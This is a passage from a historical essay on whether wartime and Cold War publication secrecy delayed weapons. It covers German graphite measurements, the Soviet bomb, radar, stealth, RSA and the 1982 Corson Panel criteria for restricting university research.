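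In the older view, Bothe's result was a blunder that secrecy kept the Germans from correcting. *Piles of piles* (2020), a survey of wartime reactor experiments, gives the correct diffusion length as about 50 centimetres and says that his result had profound consequences. Since absorption varies with the inverse square of the diffusion length, an error of that size doubles the calculated absorption. Weart wrote that publication of the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

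In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject the story of Bothe's mistake. They recalculated the German and American measurements with modern data. Both sides had used a scattering value of about 4 barns instead of the correct 4.93, which made their absorption values roughly 20% too high.

| Graphite | Reported absorption (millibarns) | Corrected absorption | Impurities, as boron (parts per million) |
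|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, used by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| National Carbon, ordinary grade | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, from purer coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon, modern value | – | 3.2 | 0 |

The corrected figure for the Siemens graphite is close to what would be expected from the boron and cadmium that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found in it. So Bothe's measurement was fairly accurate, but the graphite was impure. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, later blamed air between the bricks, but 1% of air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns. Fermi's figure of 3.0 was close to the true value largely by luck. When his colleagues repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

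Bothe did attribute too much of the absorption to carbon and too little to impurities. Boron escapes when graphite burns, so it was missing from the ash. Fermi had run into the same puzzle two weeks earlier. Szilard guessed that the boron was evaporating, but a physicist at the manufacturer, National Carbon, told him this was unlikely. The Americans solved their problem when they learned of unusually pure petroleum coke from the Kendall company in Pennsylvania. They then got the highest wartime priority for graphite, and National Carbon raised its furnace temperature from 2,400°C to about 3,000°C. Germany had lost its American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

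Publishing Fermi's number might not have helped the Germans. They already had a theoretical value, because Heisenberg had predicted 3.0 millibarns in 1939. A measurement from Columbia would have given Bothe reason to suspect his sample, but Hanle reported boron in it by April 1941 anyway. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942. It rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make, and it handed the uranium work to a civilian ministry because no weapon would be ready soon. Ord adds that Soviet physicists published a correct account of graphite as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that nobody who needed it seems to have noticed.

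The argument from materials is persuasive, but it leaves open what German officials would have done if they had been sure that graphite worked. American manufacturers also told Szilard that boron-free graphite was not worth the research, and the Americans found a way because they kept looking. Fermi's value might have made the Germans look harder, but it would not have given them Pennsylvanian coke, and even a working reactor would have left them far from a bomb. MIRI similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered because the project was far behind for other reasons.

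### Did the silence give the project away?

Readers could notice that papers on fission had stopped. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, but no American responded in print. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, saw that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. According to Scientific Russia's short profile of him, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one.

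Flerov was right, but the Kremlin had better evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg report in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. A review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, the standard history, says that the security chief Lavrenty Beria drew Stalin's attention to the Allied plans in early 1942. Flerov wrote to Stalin that April, and the army released him for nuclear work only in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed what he suspected.

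Some accounts give the missing papers more weight. Igor Golovin, who worked with the Soviet project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, called the lack of an American response one of the foundations of the Soviet belief in an American bomb, in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books. Ord dates the Soviet realisation to 1940, when prominent names began to vanish from the journals. But the silence was weak evidence by itself, because physicists were also leaving their usual work for radar. People could also learn of American censorship without noticing the missing papers themselves, as Flerov had, because TIME reported the voluntary system and remarked that the *Physical Review* had shrunk to one issue a month.

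The first release of the Smyth Report, in 1945, contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the second release later that year. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the cut that the problem was important.

### Spies, uranium and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the American test. Spies supplied far more than journals could have. In 1943 the Soviets learned from them about plutonium and about American and British work on reactors that ran on natural uranium. Kurchatov, who could not reveal his sources, offered stolen ideas to colleagues as promising lines of research (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the American bombs,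 later passed on details of the plutonium bomb.

Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can quantify the time saved, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves. He adds that most of the labour in building a bomb goes into making the uranium-235 or plutonium. The spies helped somewhat with this, but the Soviets had to work out most of it themselves.

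The supply of uranium was a tighter limit on the Soviet project. In 1943 the Soviets had a couple of tonnes, and a graphite reactor needed about 50. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, reports that General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, had gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium, and names the shortage and the ruined state of Soviet industry among the main causes of delay. Kurchatov said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first large reactor by about a year, which matches the lower estimate of the time Fuchs saved the Soviets. They also gained expertise from Germany. The CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* reports that Nikolaus Riehl and six colleagues who had made uranium metal for the German project went to the Soviet Union in 1945.

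Political will mattered at least as much. Soviet leaders knew about the American project during the war but felt no urgency, and in 1943 Kurchatov had about 20 scientists. After Hiroshima, according to The New York Review of Books, Stalin ordered a crash programme and Kurchatov could have anything he asked for. The explosion had also settled the largest uncertainty, whether a bomb would work at an affordable cost, and journal editors could not have kept that secret by withholding papers.

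American forecasts of this second lag were poor. In the autumn of 1945, Groves gave estimates ranging from five to twenty years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date. Although Groves knew more than anyone about the American project and the uranium supply, he was further off than the physicists. Gordin explains that Groves had not allowed for how ruthlessly Stalin could redirect an economy.

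### How much delay each result bought

The delays below are rough upper limits, based on when another country had the same result. They do not measure how much later a bomb arrived.

| Withheld result | When others had it | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons per fission (Columbia, March 1939) | The French published an estimate in April 1939 | None beyond a few weeks |
| Absorption by carbon (Columbia, spring 1940) | Heisenberg predicted the value in 1939; Hanle found the boron by April 1941 | Months for Germany, perhaps none |
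| Reactor calculations (Szilard, February 1940) | The Soviets corrected their design in 1943; Germany tried a lattice in February 1945 | Up to three years for the Soviets, five for Germany |
| Plutonium as bomb material (Turner, May 1940) | Germany in July 1940, Britain in early 1941, the Soviets in 1943 through spies | Two months for Germany, about three years for the Soviets |
| Small size of a uranium-235 bomb (Frisch and Peierls, spring 1940) | The Soviets worked out the principle; Germany apparently never did | Unknown, possibly the longest |

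Withholding Turner's paper gained very little time against Germany. The German idea came a month after the neptunium letter appeared and may have drawn on it, although Ord found no sign that countries that had not made the discovery themselves noticed the letter. The Soviets read the letter only three years later, after their spies had told them why plutonium mattered. Turner's paper might have gone unread for just as long if it had been published.

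Szilard's reactor paper may have been a more valuable secret than the carbon figure. In July 1939 he worked out that a reactor performs best with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator in a lattice. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures and wrongly concluded in 1940 that a reactor needed enriched uranium. German teams mostly stacked uranium and moderator in layers. Seeing the paper could have saved both of them years of thought. But the Soviets would still have lacked uranium, and the German invasion in 1941 had made their project a lower priority. The lattice would have brought Germany closer to a working reactor, but not to a plant for extracting plutonium or a way to detonate it.

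The least public of these secrets, and probably the most important, was a 1940 calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, that a bomb needed only a small mass of uranium-235. They sent it to the British government in a memorandum and did not publish it. Such a bomb depends on fast neutrons, because with slow ones the heat pushes the uranium apart before much of it has split. German physicists do not seem to have considered this kind of bomb. A published paper could have changed their estimate of the work required, even if Germany still had no way to separate enough uranium-235.

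Secrecy slowed the Allies as well. The Americans overlooked the fast-neutron design for two years. The British sent a report explaining the design, but Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. In 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. His visit, rather than any journal paper, led the American project to expand, from $15 million spent in its first three years to about $1.8 billion in the next three.

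## Which discoveries took decades to reach weapons, and who foresaw it?

Physicists thought of a bomb within weeks of learning about fission. Other results were published decades before armed forces used them, and even experts were poor at predicting when or how that would happen. The histories of number theory, the scattering of radio waves and radio detection are documented well enough to show what each needed before armed forces could use it.

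### Number theory and secret messages

G. H. Hardy, one of the leading number theorists of his time, wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that "real mathematics has no effects on war." His examples were relativity and number theory, which is the study of whole numbers, especially primes. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a warlike purpose for either for many years. Skovsmose, in *Hardy's deep sigh*, traces this view to Hardy's belief that real mathematics had no useful applications and so could do no harm.

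When Hardy's *A Mathematician's Apology* came out in November 1940, Frisch and Peierls had already told the British government how small a uranium bomb could be. Relativity explains where the energy of such a bomb comes from, so Hardy's claim that relativity was unlikely to have a military use for many years was doubtful when he made it. He said the same of number theory, and that prediction held for more than thirty years.

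In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption. Until then two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In the new scheme anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can unlock it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical way to do this with primes. It works as follows, with tiny numbers in place of the real ones:

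1. The receiver chooses two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33.
2. She subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 2 × 10 = 20. She then picks two numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The numbers 3 and 7 will do, because 3 × 7 = 21.
3. She publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 and the two primes secret.
4. Someone who wants to send her the number 4 raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
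5. She raises 31 to the power 7, which gives 27,512,614,111, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

The last step always works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. An eavesdropper who knows 33 and 3 can find the secret 7 by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. A computer can multiply two such primes in an instant, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

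Euler's theorem was about two centuries old when cryptographers put it to use. Before computers, nobody could raise enormous numbers to enormous powers quickly, and few people needed to exchange secrets with strangers. Diffie and Hellman were the first to publish the idea of separate keys for locking and unlocking. The method with primes followed within a year, and a dispute soon began over whether cryptographers should be free to publish. Armed forces adopted public-key encryption later still. Even a censor who foresaw all this in 1940 would have had nothing to withhold, because the theorem was already in textbooks.

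### Radio waves at an edge

A radar sends out radio waves and detects the echo from a target. When the waves hit metal, they drive electric currents in its surface, and the currents send out new waves, some of which return to the radar. Physicists can therefore calculate the echo from the currents. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev improved this calculation for metal bodies with sharp edges in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (1962).

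The older method, physical optics, treats each small patch of the lit surface as part of an infinite flat sheet. The density of the current on the patch is then

**j**₀ = (*c* / 2π) (**n** × **H**₀)

where *c* is the speed of light, **n** is the direction perpendicular to the surface and **H**₀ is the magnetic field of the incoming wave. On the shadowed side the method sets the current to zero. The true current is **j**₀ + **j**₁, where **j**₁ is an extra current that appears wherever the surface departs from a flat sheet. Near an edge **j**₁ can be as strong as **j**₀, but it usually fades within about a wavelength.

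Ufimtsev calculated the waves that **j**₁ sends out without calculating the current itself. He treated the metal near each edge as the edge of an infinite wedge, for which physicists already had an exact solution, and added the resulting waves to those from **j**₀. For more precision, he included waves that travel along the surface from one edge and scatter again at another. He did this for strips, discs, cylinders and cones, but not for aircraft.

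The correction matters most for shapes that reflect very little back to the radar. A flat panel tilted away from the radar sends its main reflection elsewhere, like a mirror held at an angle. Much of the echo that does return comes from the panel's edges, where physical optics is least accurate. With Ufimtsev's correction, designers could estimate the strength of a faceted shape's echo from each direction and compare many shapes on a computer before building any.

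The US Air Force translated the book in 1971 and approved the translation for unlimited public distribution. *Pytor Ufimtsev*, a short and thinly sourced web profile, says that the Soviet Union almost completely ignored the work. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the American aircraft maker Lockheed, read the translation and turned the method into a computer program within months. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* also describes the theory as central to Lockheed's stealth design. Ben Rich, who oversaw Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft, called it a "Rosetta Stone breakthrough". William Perry, who ran research and development at the Pentagon under President Carter, believed in stealth and funded it, according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*. The F-117 first flew in 1981 and entered combat in Panama in December 1989, 27 years after the book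 appeared.

In the foreword to Ufimtsev's 1962 book, the physicist L. A. Vaynshteyn wrote that some of the results were "of interest for radar". He didn't mention aircraft that barely show up on radar, and the American officials who released the translation nine years later do not seem to have thought of them either. A ban on publishing anything of interest for radar would have covered the book, along with a good part of antenna theory. It might not have gained much time, since Ufimtsev's introduction mentions others who were publishing on similar problems at about the same time, mostly with other methods.

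### Radio echoes

Heinrich Hertz showed in Karlsruhe between 1886 and 1888 that metal reflects radio waves. Christian Hülsmeyer, a German engineer in his early twenties, wanted to use this to prevent ship collisions. On 17 May 1904 he demonstrated a spark transmitter and a receiver side by side in Cologne. According to ETHW's *Radar Predecessor, 1904*, a bell rang when a barge passed several hundred metres away.

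Hülsmeyer foresaw a military use for his device at once. Bauer (2004), in *Hülsmeyer's early radar commitments*, found from newspaper reports that Hülsmeyer had discussed how it might serve in a future war. Radar first played a part in a war 35 years later. In June 1904 Hülsmeyer showed the device in Rotterdam harbour to delegates from shipping lines, who recorded that the principle was correct, although the apparatus could not yet measure distance. A later trial at the Hook of Holland failed, and in June 1905 the delegates noted that "probably nothing more will be heard of it". The radio company Telefunken turned down the patents that August, and Hülsmeyer wound up his firm in October.

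Bauer attributes the failure to the receiver's lack of a tuned circuit. Without one, it could not tell its own echo from other radio signals, and there were coastal wireless stations near the Hook. Ferdinand Braun and Guglielmo Marconi held the patents on tuning. Colin doubts that the device could detect distant echoes at all. The metal plate between transmitter and receiver would have cut the direct signal by 10 to 20 decibels (a factor of 10 to 100), far too little for an echo from a few miles away to stand out. If Colin is right, the delegates were shrewder than they seem, because the machine they rejected did not work well enough.

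Secrecy did not delay radar's military use. Bauer notes in *Some aspects of the history of radar, 1910 up to 1937* that British magazines reported on Hülsmeyer's patents. In February 1916 Richard Scherl, who had never heard of Hülsmeyer, sent the German navy details of a similar device that he had built with a science-fiction writer, but the navy did not take it up (NavWeaps, *German Naval Radar*). As late as January 1934, Telefunken refused to help when the German navy's scientist Rudolf Kühnhold tried the idea.

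Fear of bombers changed this in Britain. By the 1930s engineers also had much better transmitters and receivers. *Radar in World War II*, an encyclopedia article, describes how a government committee had Robert Watson-Watt look into a radio "death ray" in early 1935. Watson-Watt and his assistant Arnold Wilkins replied that radio would be more useful for finding aircraft, and on 26 February they detected one. When war broke out four and a half years later, stations along the south and east coasts could detect an aircraft at 15,000 feet from about 150 miles away, according to *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001).

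### The magnetron that several countries invented

Those stations used wavelengths of 10 to 13 metres and needed huge aerials. A radar for an aircraft or a small warship needed a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, at which existing radio valves produced very little power. The cavity magnetron solved this problem by using a magnetic field to make electrons circle inside a copper block. As the electrons pass the openings of hollows cut into the metal, they set off a strong oscillation, somewhat as air does when it blows across the neck of a bottle.

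John Randall and Harry Boot first ran their cavity magnetron at Birmingham University on 21 February 1940. It produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres, about a hundred times the power previously possible. By May 1941, fifteen months later, the Royal Navy had an operational radar built around the device that was small enough to fit on a corvette and could detect a surfaced submarine at night.

*The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) shows that little in Randall and Boot's cavity magnetron was new, though the two knew nothing of the earlier work. A Bell Laboratories engineer had filed a patent on a cavity design in 1934. N. F. Alekseev and D. D. Malairov got 300 watts at 9 centimetres in Leningrad in 1936–37. In April 1939 the Japanese engineer Shigeru Nakajima, working in secret, reached 500 watts at 10 centimetres. When he saw the British device in a London museum in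 1953, he could hardly tell it from his own. The Soviet physicists published their design in April 1940, while Britain kept its own strictly secret, yet Redhead found no sign that any Soviet radar used the published design.

The Soviet magnetron's cathode, the part that emits electrons, burned out when its makers pushed for more power. In the spring of 1940, Maurice Ponte brought to Britain a French magnetron whose oxide-coated cathode could withstand higher power. His laboratory had exchanged visits with the General Electric Company's engineers at Wembley for years. The Wembley engineers put an oxide-coated cathode into the British design, and by August they had about 10 kilowatts. Ponte did not learn the British secret during the visit. Japan also had a good design, but according to Redhead it lacked factories and material for the magnets.

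Historians disagree about how much the Germans knew. Redhead says that they were astonished by the magnetron in a bomber that crashed in 1943, and that nobody in Germany had worked on cavity designs. But Blanchard and colleagues list a Telefunken engineer's 1938 patent application. The radio astronomer Bernard Lovell, who had helped to develop the bomber's radar, later obtained a secret 1943 report by Otto Hachenberg of Telefunken. Lovell recounts in *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron* that the report described the device as a copy of a Russian patent, and that Hachenberg told him in the 1970s that he had not been particularly surprised by it. A report from the time is better evidence than a general impression of astonishment, at least for Telefunken. Hachenberg said Germany had not used the magnetron because Hitler had ordered engineers to carry on with existing equipment.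 Lovell's own group nearly had to stop for the same reason, until a deputy director persuaded his superior to let them continue.

Concern for secrecy also delayed the magnetron's use, according to Lovell. He recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the Americans objected in the autumn of 1942 to flying it over enemy territory. In *My paper on the story of the magnetron* he estimates the delay at six months, and says that with an earlier start the aircraft hunting submarines would have saved nearly a million tons of merchant shipping. He calls this "just calculation", and it depends on how fast the Germans would have reacted. The secret probably had some value, because a captured set would have shown the Germans which wavelength to listen for, even if Telefunken already understood the device.

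### What ended each wait

| Result | Published or shown | Use | Lag | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem | Eighteenth century | Encryption with primes, 1977 | About two centuries | Computers and the idea of two keys |
| Ufimtsev's edge waves | 1962 | F-117 in combat, 1989 | 27 years | A translation, a reader at Lockheed, computing power and a Pentagon sponsor |
| Hülsmeyer's radio echoes | 1904 | British radar chain in wartime, 1939 | 35 years | Better radio parts and the threat of bombers |
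| Randall and Boot's magnetron | Run in February 1940, kept secret | Naval radar, May 1941 | 15 months | A durable cathode and an urgent need |

Most of the events that led to military use happened outside the field that produced the result. Hardy could not predict from his knowledge of primes when computers would arrive, nor could Ufimtsev predict from his knowledge of diffraction what the Pentagon would pay for in the 1970s. Experts also erred in both directions. Hardy foresaw no use for his work, and Rutherford did not foresee atomic power, but Hülsmeyer expected to sell his apparatus within months.

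The final step to military use was also short compared with the wait before it. Overholser wrote his program in months, and Watson-Watt's group went from a first test to a working radar chain in under five years. An official who saw that a result had gone unused for thirty years could easily conclude that it was harmless just before someone supplied the part needed to use it.

### Can anyone forecast the lag?

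Studies of forecasts are more encouraging than these histories. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020, taken from works written mostly in the 1990s, including a magazine article, a report for a defence think tank and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed in any country, as a tested system, a product for sale or equipment in use. Scores ranged from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with partial credit in between, and averaged 0.76. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87. Predictions about physical technology, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65, and those about weapons that fire at targets in direct view averaged only 0.50.

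An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti describe, found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead came true. It counted a forecast as correct only if the event fell within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, even a weapon that arrived in 2001. Their 0.76 therefore measures whether forecasters can name technologies that will exist by a given date. A rule based on the lag requires predicting how many years away the use is. The 14% is a better guide to how often such predictions succeed, although it comes from technology forecasts in general.

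Kott and Perconti also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, for which publication matters most. They acknowledge that they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, so their method would not have counted a failure in 1940 to foresee the military use of number theory.

An editor has to work out which weapons a paper could lead to, which is harder than the forecasters' task of judging whether a given weapon would exist. Even a perfect list of future weapons wouldn't solve the editor's problem. Someone in 1962 could well have predicted aircraft that were hard to see on radar, but would have had trouble naming a book about discs and cylinders as one of the sources for their design.

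### Futile restriction or risky openness?

These histories support two opposite arguments. The first is that restriction is futile because nobody can pick out the papers that will matter. Soviet censors could have been sure of stopping Ufimtsev's book only by suppressing much of diffraction theory, and that would have hampered their own radio engineers. Secrecy would also have protected less than it seemed to, since several countries built cavity magnetrons independently.

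The other argument is that openness is riskier than it looks. People assessing a paper can count only the uses they can think of, so they underestimate the harm if some harmful uses are still unknown. By the time those uses are discovered, nobody can take the paper back. For example, the Soviet Union published a method that it barely used, and the United States later used it to build a bomber.

The claim about risk seems right, but it applies equally to benefits. Public-key encryption now protects ordinary payments, and radar guides airliners and tracks storms. Nobody assessing the early papers would have counted those uses either. Unknown uses therefore make every result both more dangerous and more valuable than it appears, by amounts nobody can estimate in advance. They give an official no reason to hold back one paper that looks far from practical use over another.

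The claim that restriction is futile is strongest for early, general results and weakens as a specific use emerges. In 1962 a censor had only Ufimtsev's theory of edge diffraction to judge. By the late 1970s American officials had Overholser's program and the plans for a particular aircraft, whose purpose was clear to them. They kept the F-117 secret until 1988, although anyone could still order the translation of Ufimtsev's book.

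## Where has the lag been written into rules on research?

The clearest attempt to turn the lag into a rule came in 1982 from an American panel chaired by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. The Corson Panel proposed that the government not restrict university research unless it met four conditions, the first of which was that "the time from basic science to application is short". Three years later the Reagan administration accepted much of the panel's reasoning but not its conditions. Since then, time has appeared in rules on research mostly in definitions of basic research or as a limit on how long secrecy lasts.

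### The fear of Soviet gains

The National Academies panel's 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, traces the alarm in Washington to four beliefs. First, officials thought that the American lead in some military technologies was shrinking, and that the Soviet Union could not have caught up without Western knowledge. Second, weapons increasingly depended on fields such as lasers and microelectronics, so scientists at the research frontier were closer to military uses than they may have intended. Third, private companies paid for much of this work, which put it beyond the government's usual controls. Fourth, the détente of the 1970s had multiplied the trade deals and scientific exchanges through which knowledge could leak. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the Soviet network of agents in the West to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner".

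In August 1982, after the panel had finished its discussions, the Defense Department intervened in an optics conference in San Diego because Soviet and East European visitors would be there. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 planned papers, many with only a few days' warning. Most of the withdrawn papers came from government employees or department-funded work, so the department could have reviewed them much earlier. In *What price security?*, Corson expected many of them to appear in the published proceedings anyway.

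### What the panel heard

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored the study. The panel's 19 members included a former under secretary of defense, a former director of the National Security Agency and several university presidents. All the members received clearance for secret briefings, and six with the highest clearance questioned the intelligence agencies separately.

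Intelligence officials said that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union acquired from the West. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and publications, and only a small percentage from contacts with scientists and students. Much of this technology was hardware. In microelectronics alone, it included hundreds of machines for making chips, such as furnaces, crystal pullers and etchers.

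The agencies showed the panel no documented case in which open scientific communication had caused a serious loss. Their evidence about universities was mainly stories about Soviet-bloc visitors who strayed from their agreed field of study, broke travel restrictions or, in one or two cases, did something clearly illegal. The panel could not link any of these episodes to an improvement in a Soviet weapon. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) adds that some intelligence officers found long hours in the library suspicious, a standard that would also cast suspicion on most American researchers.

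The panel admitted that this evidence was incomplete. The committee studying the leaks had received that task only in late 1981, and the agencies had concentrated on spying and illegal sales. To prove a loss through publication, an analyst would have to follow a result from an American laboratory to a Soviet one and then into a particular weapon. Project Hindsight's teams had found such tracing slow even though they could interview the designers. Still, the agencies had traced serious losses through other channels. Their failure to trace any through open science suggests that such losses were smaller, but does not prove there were none.

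### Why the panel worried more about know-how

The panel reasoned that published science seldom has a direct military use, whereas know-how often does. It used "know-how" to mean tacit knowledge, especially the "recipe" for making something. A Soviet engineer could read everything published on the physics of silicon and still be unable to manufacture a good chip. The engineer would learn far more by working for a year in a laboratory that made them. The panel therefore considered a foreign visitor's long stay in a research group more dangerous than a journal article or a quick look at the equipment.

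The panel also thought that Soviet weapon designers were slow to adopt new science. Alexander (1982) explains why in *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, a RAND Corporation study for the panel. Soviet research institutes, design bureaus and factories were separate organisations with different incentives. Designers did best by reusing proven parts, so most new weapons were modest improvements on old ones. Even copying was slow. Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to duplicate the American B-29 bomber, and Soviet engineers later tried to duplicate American chips. People who did such work complained that each copy set Soviet research back by nearly as many years as it took to make, although Alexander notes that they had reason to make excuses.

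Alexander's study also contains evidence against relying on this delay. Civilian scientists' support for the Soviet military had grown severalfold since the 1960s. Counts based on the accounts of former Soviet scientists suggested that almost half the institutes of the Academy of Sciences had taken part in military research. Alexander concluded that contacts with Western scientists had become more likely to help the Soviet military. In a footnote, the panel mentioned a claim it had not been able to investigate, that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often than the United States and so had earlier chances to use new technology. The slow Soviet lag was therefore a reasonable guess about one rival in 1982 but a poor basis for a permanent rule.

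The panel argued more broadly that "security by accomplishment" would outlast security by secrecy. Secrets leak, and other people eventually make the same discoveries. A country that depends on staying ahead needs its scientists to find errors quickly, borrow methods from other fields and train students, all of which secrecy hinders. The panel's main example was the transistor. Its inventors' knowledge spread freely in the early 1950s, and the American electronics and computer industries gained an enormous lead. The panel added that basic research might have applications 10 to 20 years later, often in unexpected ways, so anyone trying to guard those applications would have to control wide areas of science.

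This argument depends on the United States being faster than its rivals at turning shared knowledge into products. The panel believed it was, and expected American industry to keep its advantage even though adversaries would read the same papers. If a rival's factories were as fast as American ones, openness would still help American scientists, but it would no longer guarantee a military lead.

### Four conditions, all of them necessary

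According to the National Academies, the government should not restrict access to any university research, basic or applied, unless the technology involved meets all of these criteria:

1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of production.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
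4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel gave two examples of research that should stay unrestricted. Work on monoclonal antibodies, identical antibodies that laboratories produce in quantity, moved quickly from discovery to application, but the panel saw no way for it to yield a significant military advance. Aerodynamic design obviously mattered to air forces, but the science was mature and changed slowly. The panel's most visible example of research that might need limits was part of microelectronics, because university laboratories were developing manufacturing processes with possible military uses.

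Under these criteria, a short lag is necessary for restriction but not sufficient. The first criterion covers the time to any application, including a civilian one, and the third concerns military gains. Neither gives a number of years. The panel said that basic research might take 10 to 20 years to lead to applications, which suggests that "short" meant well under 10 years, but reviewers could reasonably disagree about a technology that needed seven.

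The first criterion has a practical advantage over a forecast for each paper because it applies to a whole technology, and an official can observe how quickly new results in microelectronics have been reaching factories. But a fast-moving field also contains papers that nobody will use for decades, and the other criteria would have to screen those out.

Suppose American officials had applied the panel's test in 1940, with Germany in place of the Soviet Union. Louis Turner's paper on plutonium would not have met the fourth criterion for restriction, because German physicists could find the same result, and did so within two months. The test would therefore have let Turner publish, and his paper would have helped Germany little. But the officials would have had to guess what German physicists knew, and the same guess could have led them to release Frisch and Peierls's calculation of the size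 of a uranium-235 bomb, a calculation the Germans apparently never made. The criterion replaces some of the uncertainty about the time lag with uncertainty about what a rival's scientists know.

### What could happen to research that met the test

The panel divided university research into a very large open category, a small classified one and a narrow "gray area". For the gray area, where research met all four criteria but did not warrant classification, the panel allowed only limits written into a contract or another agreement beforehand. The government could bar citizens of designated countries from working on a project it paid for, but could not keep them out of classrooms or buildings.

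The government could also ask to see certain manuscripts. Authors would send them to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to request changes. It could not order them, and the university kept the right to publish. Corson pointed out, however, that the government would still have strong bargaining power because it could classify the research or cancel the contract. An author who refused a suggested cut might risk the next year's funding. The panel thought that voluntary review, which had begun for cryptography papers a few years earlier, was unlikely to work in most other fields.

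In separate advice on classification, the National Academies panel said officials should consider classifying government-supported research if it "demonstrably will lead to military products in a short time". This advice depended more on the lag than the four criteria did, because it did not mention other countries' knowledge. But officials only had to consider classification, and "demonstrably" meant that a possible military product was not enough. They would need something like a weapon programme that already needs the result.

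Corson foresaw trouble in applying all this. Nobody writing a contract could anticipate everything the research might find, and a cautious contract officer might add restrictions to avoid blame. The government's existing list of militarily critical technologies showed the danger of listing everything. It ran to about 700 pages and included high-vacuum technology and methods for making ordinary industrial magnets. Much of the list was secret, so people could break the rules based on it without being able to read it. Corson wanted the government to "build high walls around narrow areas" instead.

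### How Directive 189 removed the middle category

The Reagan White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as National Security Decision Directive 189, cites the panel's conclusion that universities had contributed little to the leaks. The directive made classification the tool for controlling federally funded fundamental research. It left the products of such research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and required agencies to review their grants before awarding them and periodically afterwards.

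The directive left out the panel's four criteria and the gray area with its 60-day review. Fundamental research stayed open unless the government classified it, so officials no longer had to judge whether an application was near. This rule was much easier to administer than the panel's test. It also gave more protection to fast-moving fields, since a chip researcher whose work met all four criteria could publish freely if no agency was willing to classify it.

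An official deciding whether to classify a grant would naturally ask how soon the results could help an enemy, but the directive neither required that question nor set a threshold for the lag. Officials also had to decide on classification early, when the lag was hardest to predict. The later reviews let them correct a mistake, but by then the researchers might already have published.

Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive's last sentence, which forbade other restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export control rests on statutes, so much depended on whether the export rules themselves exempted such research.

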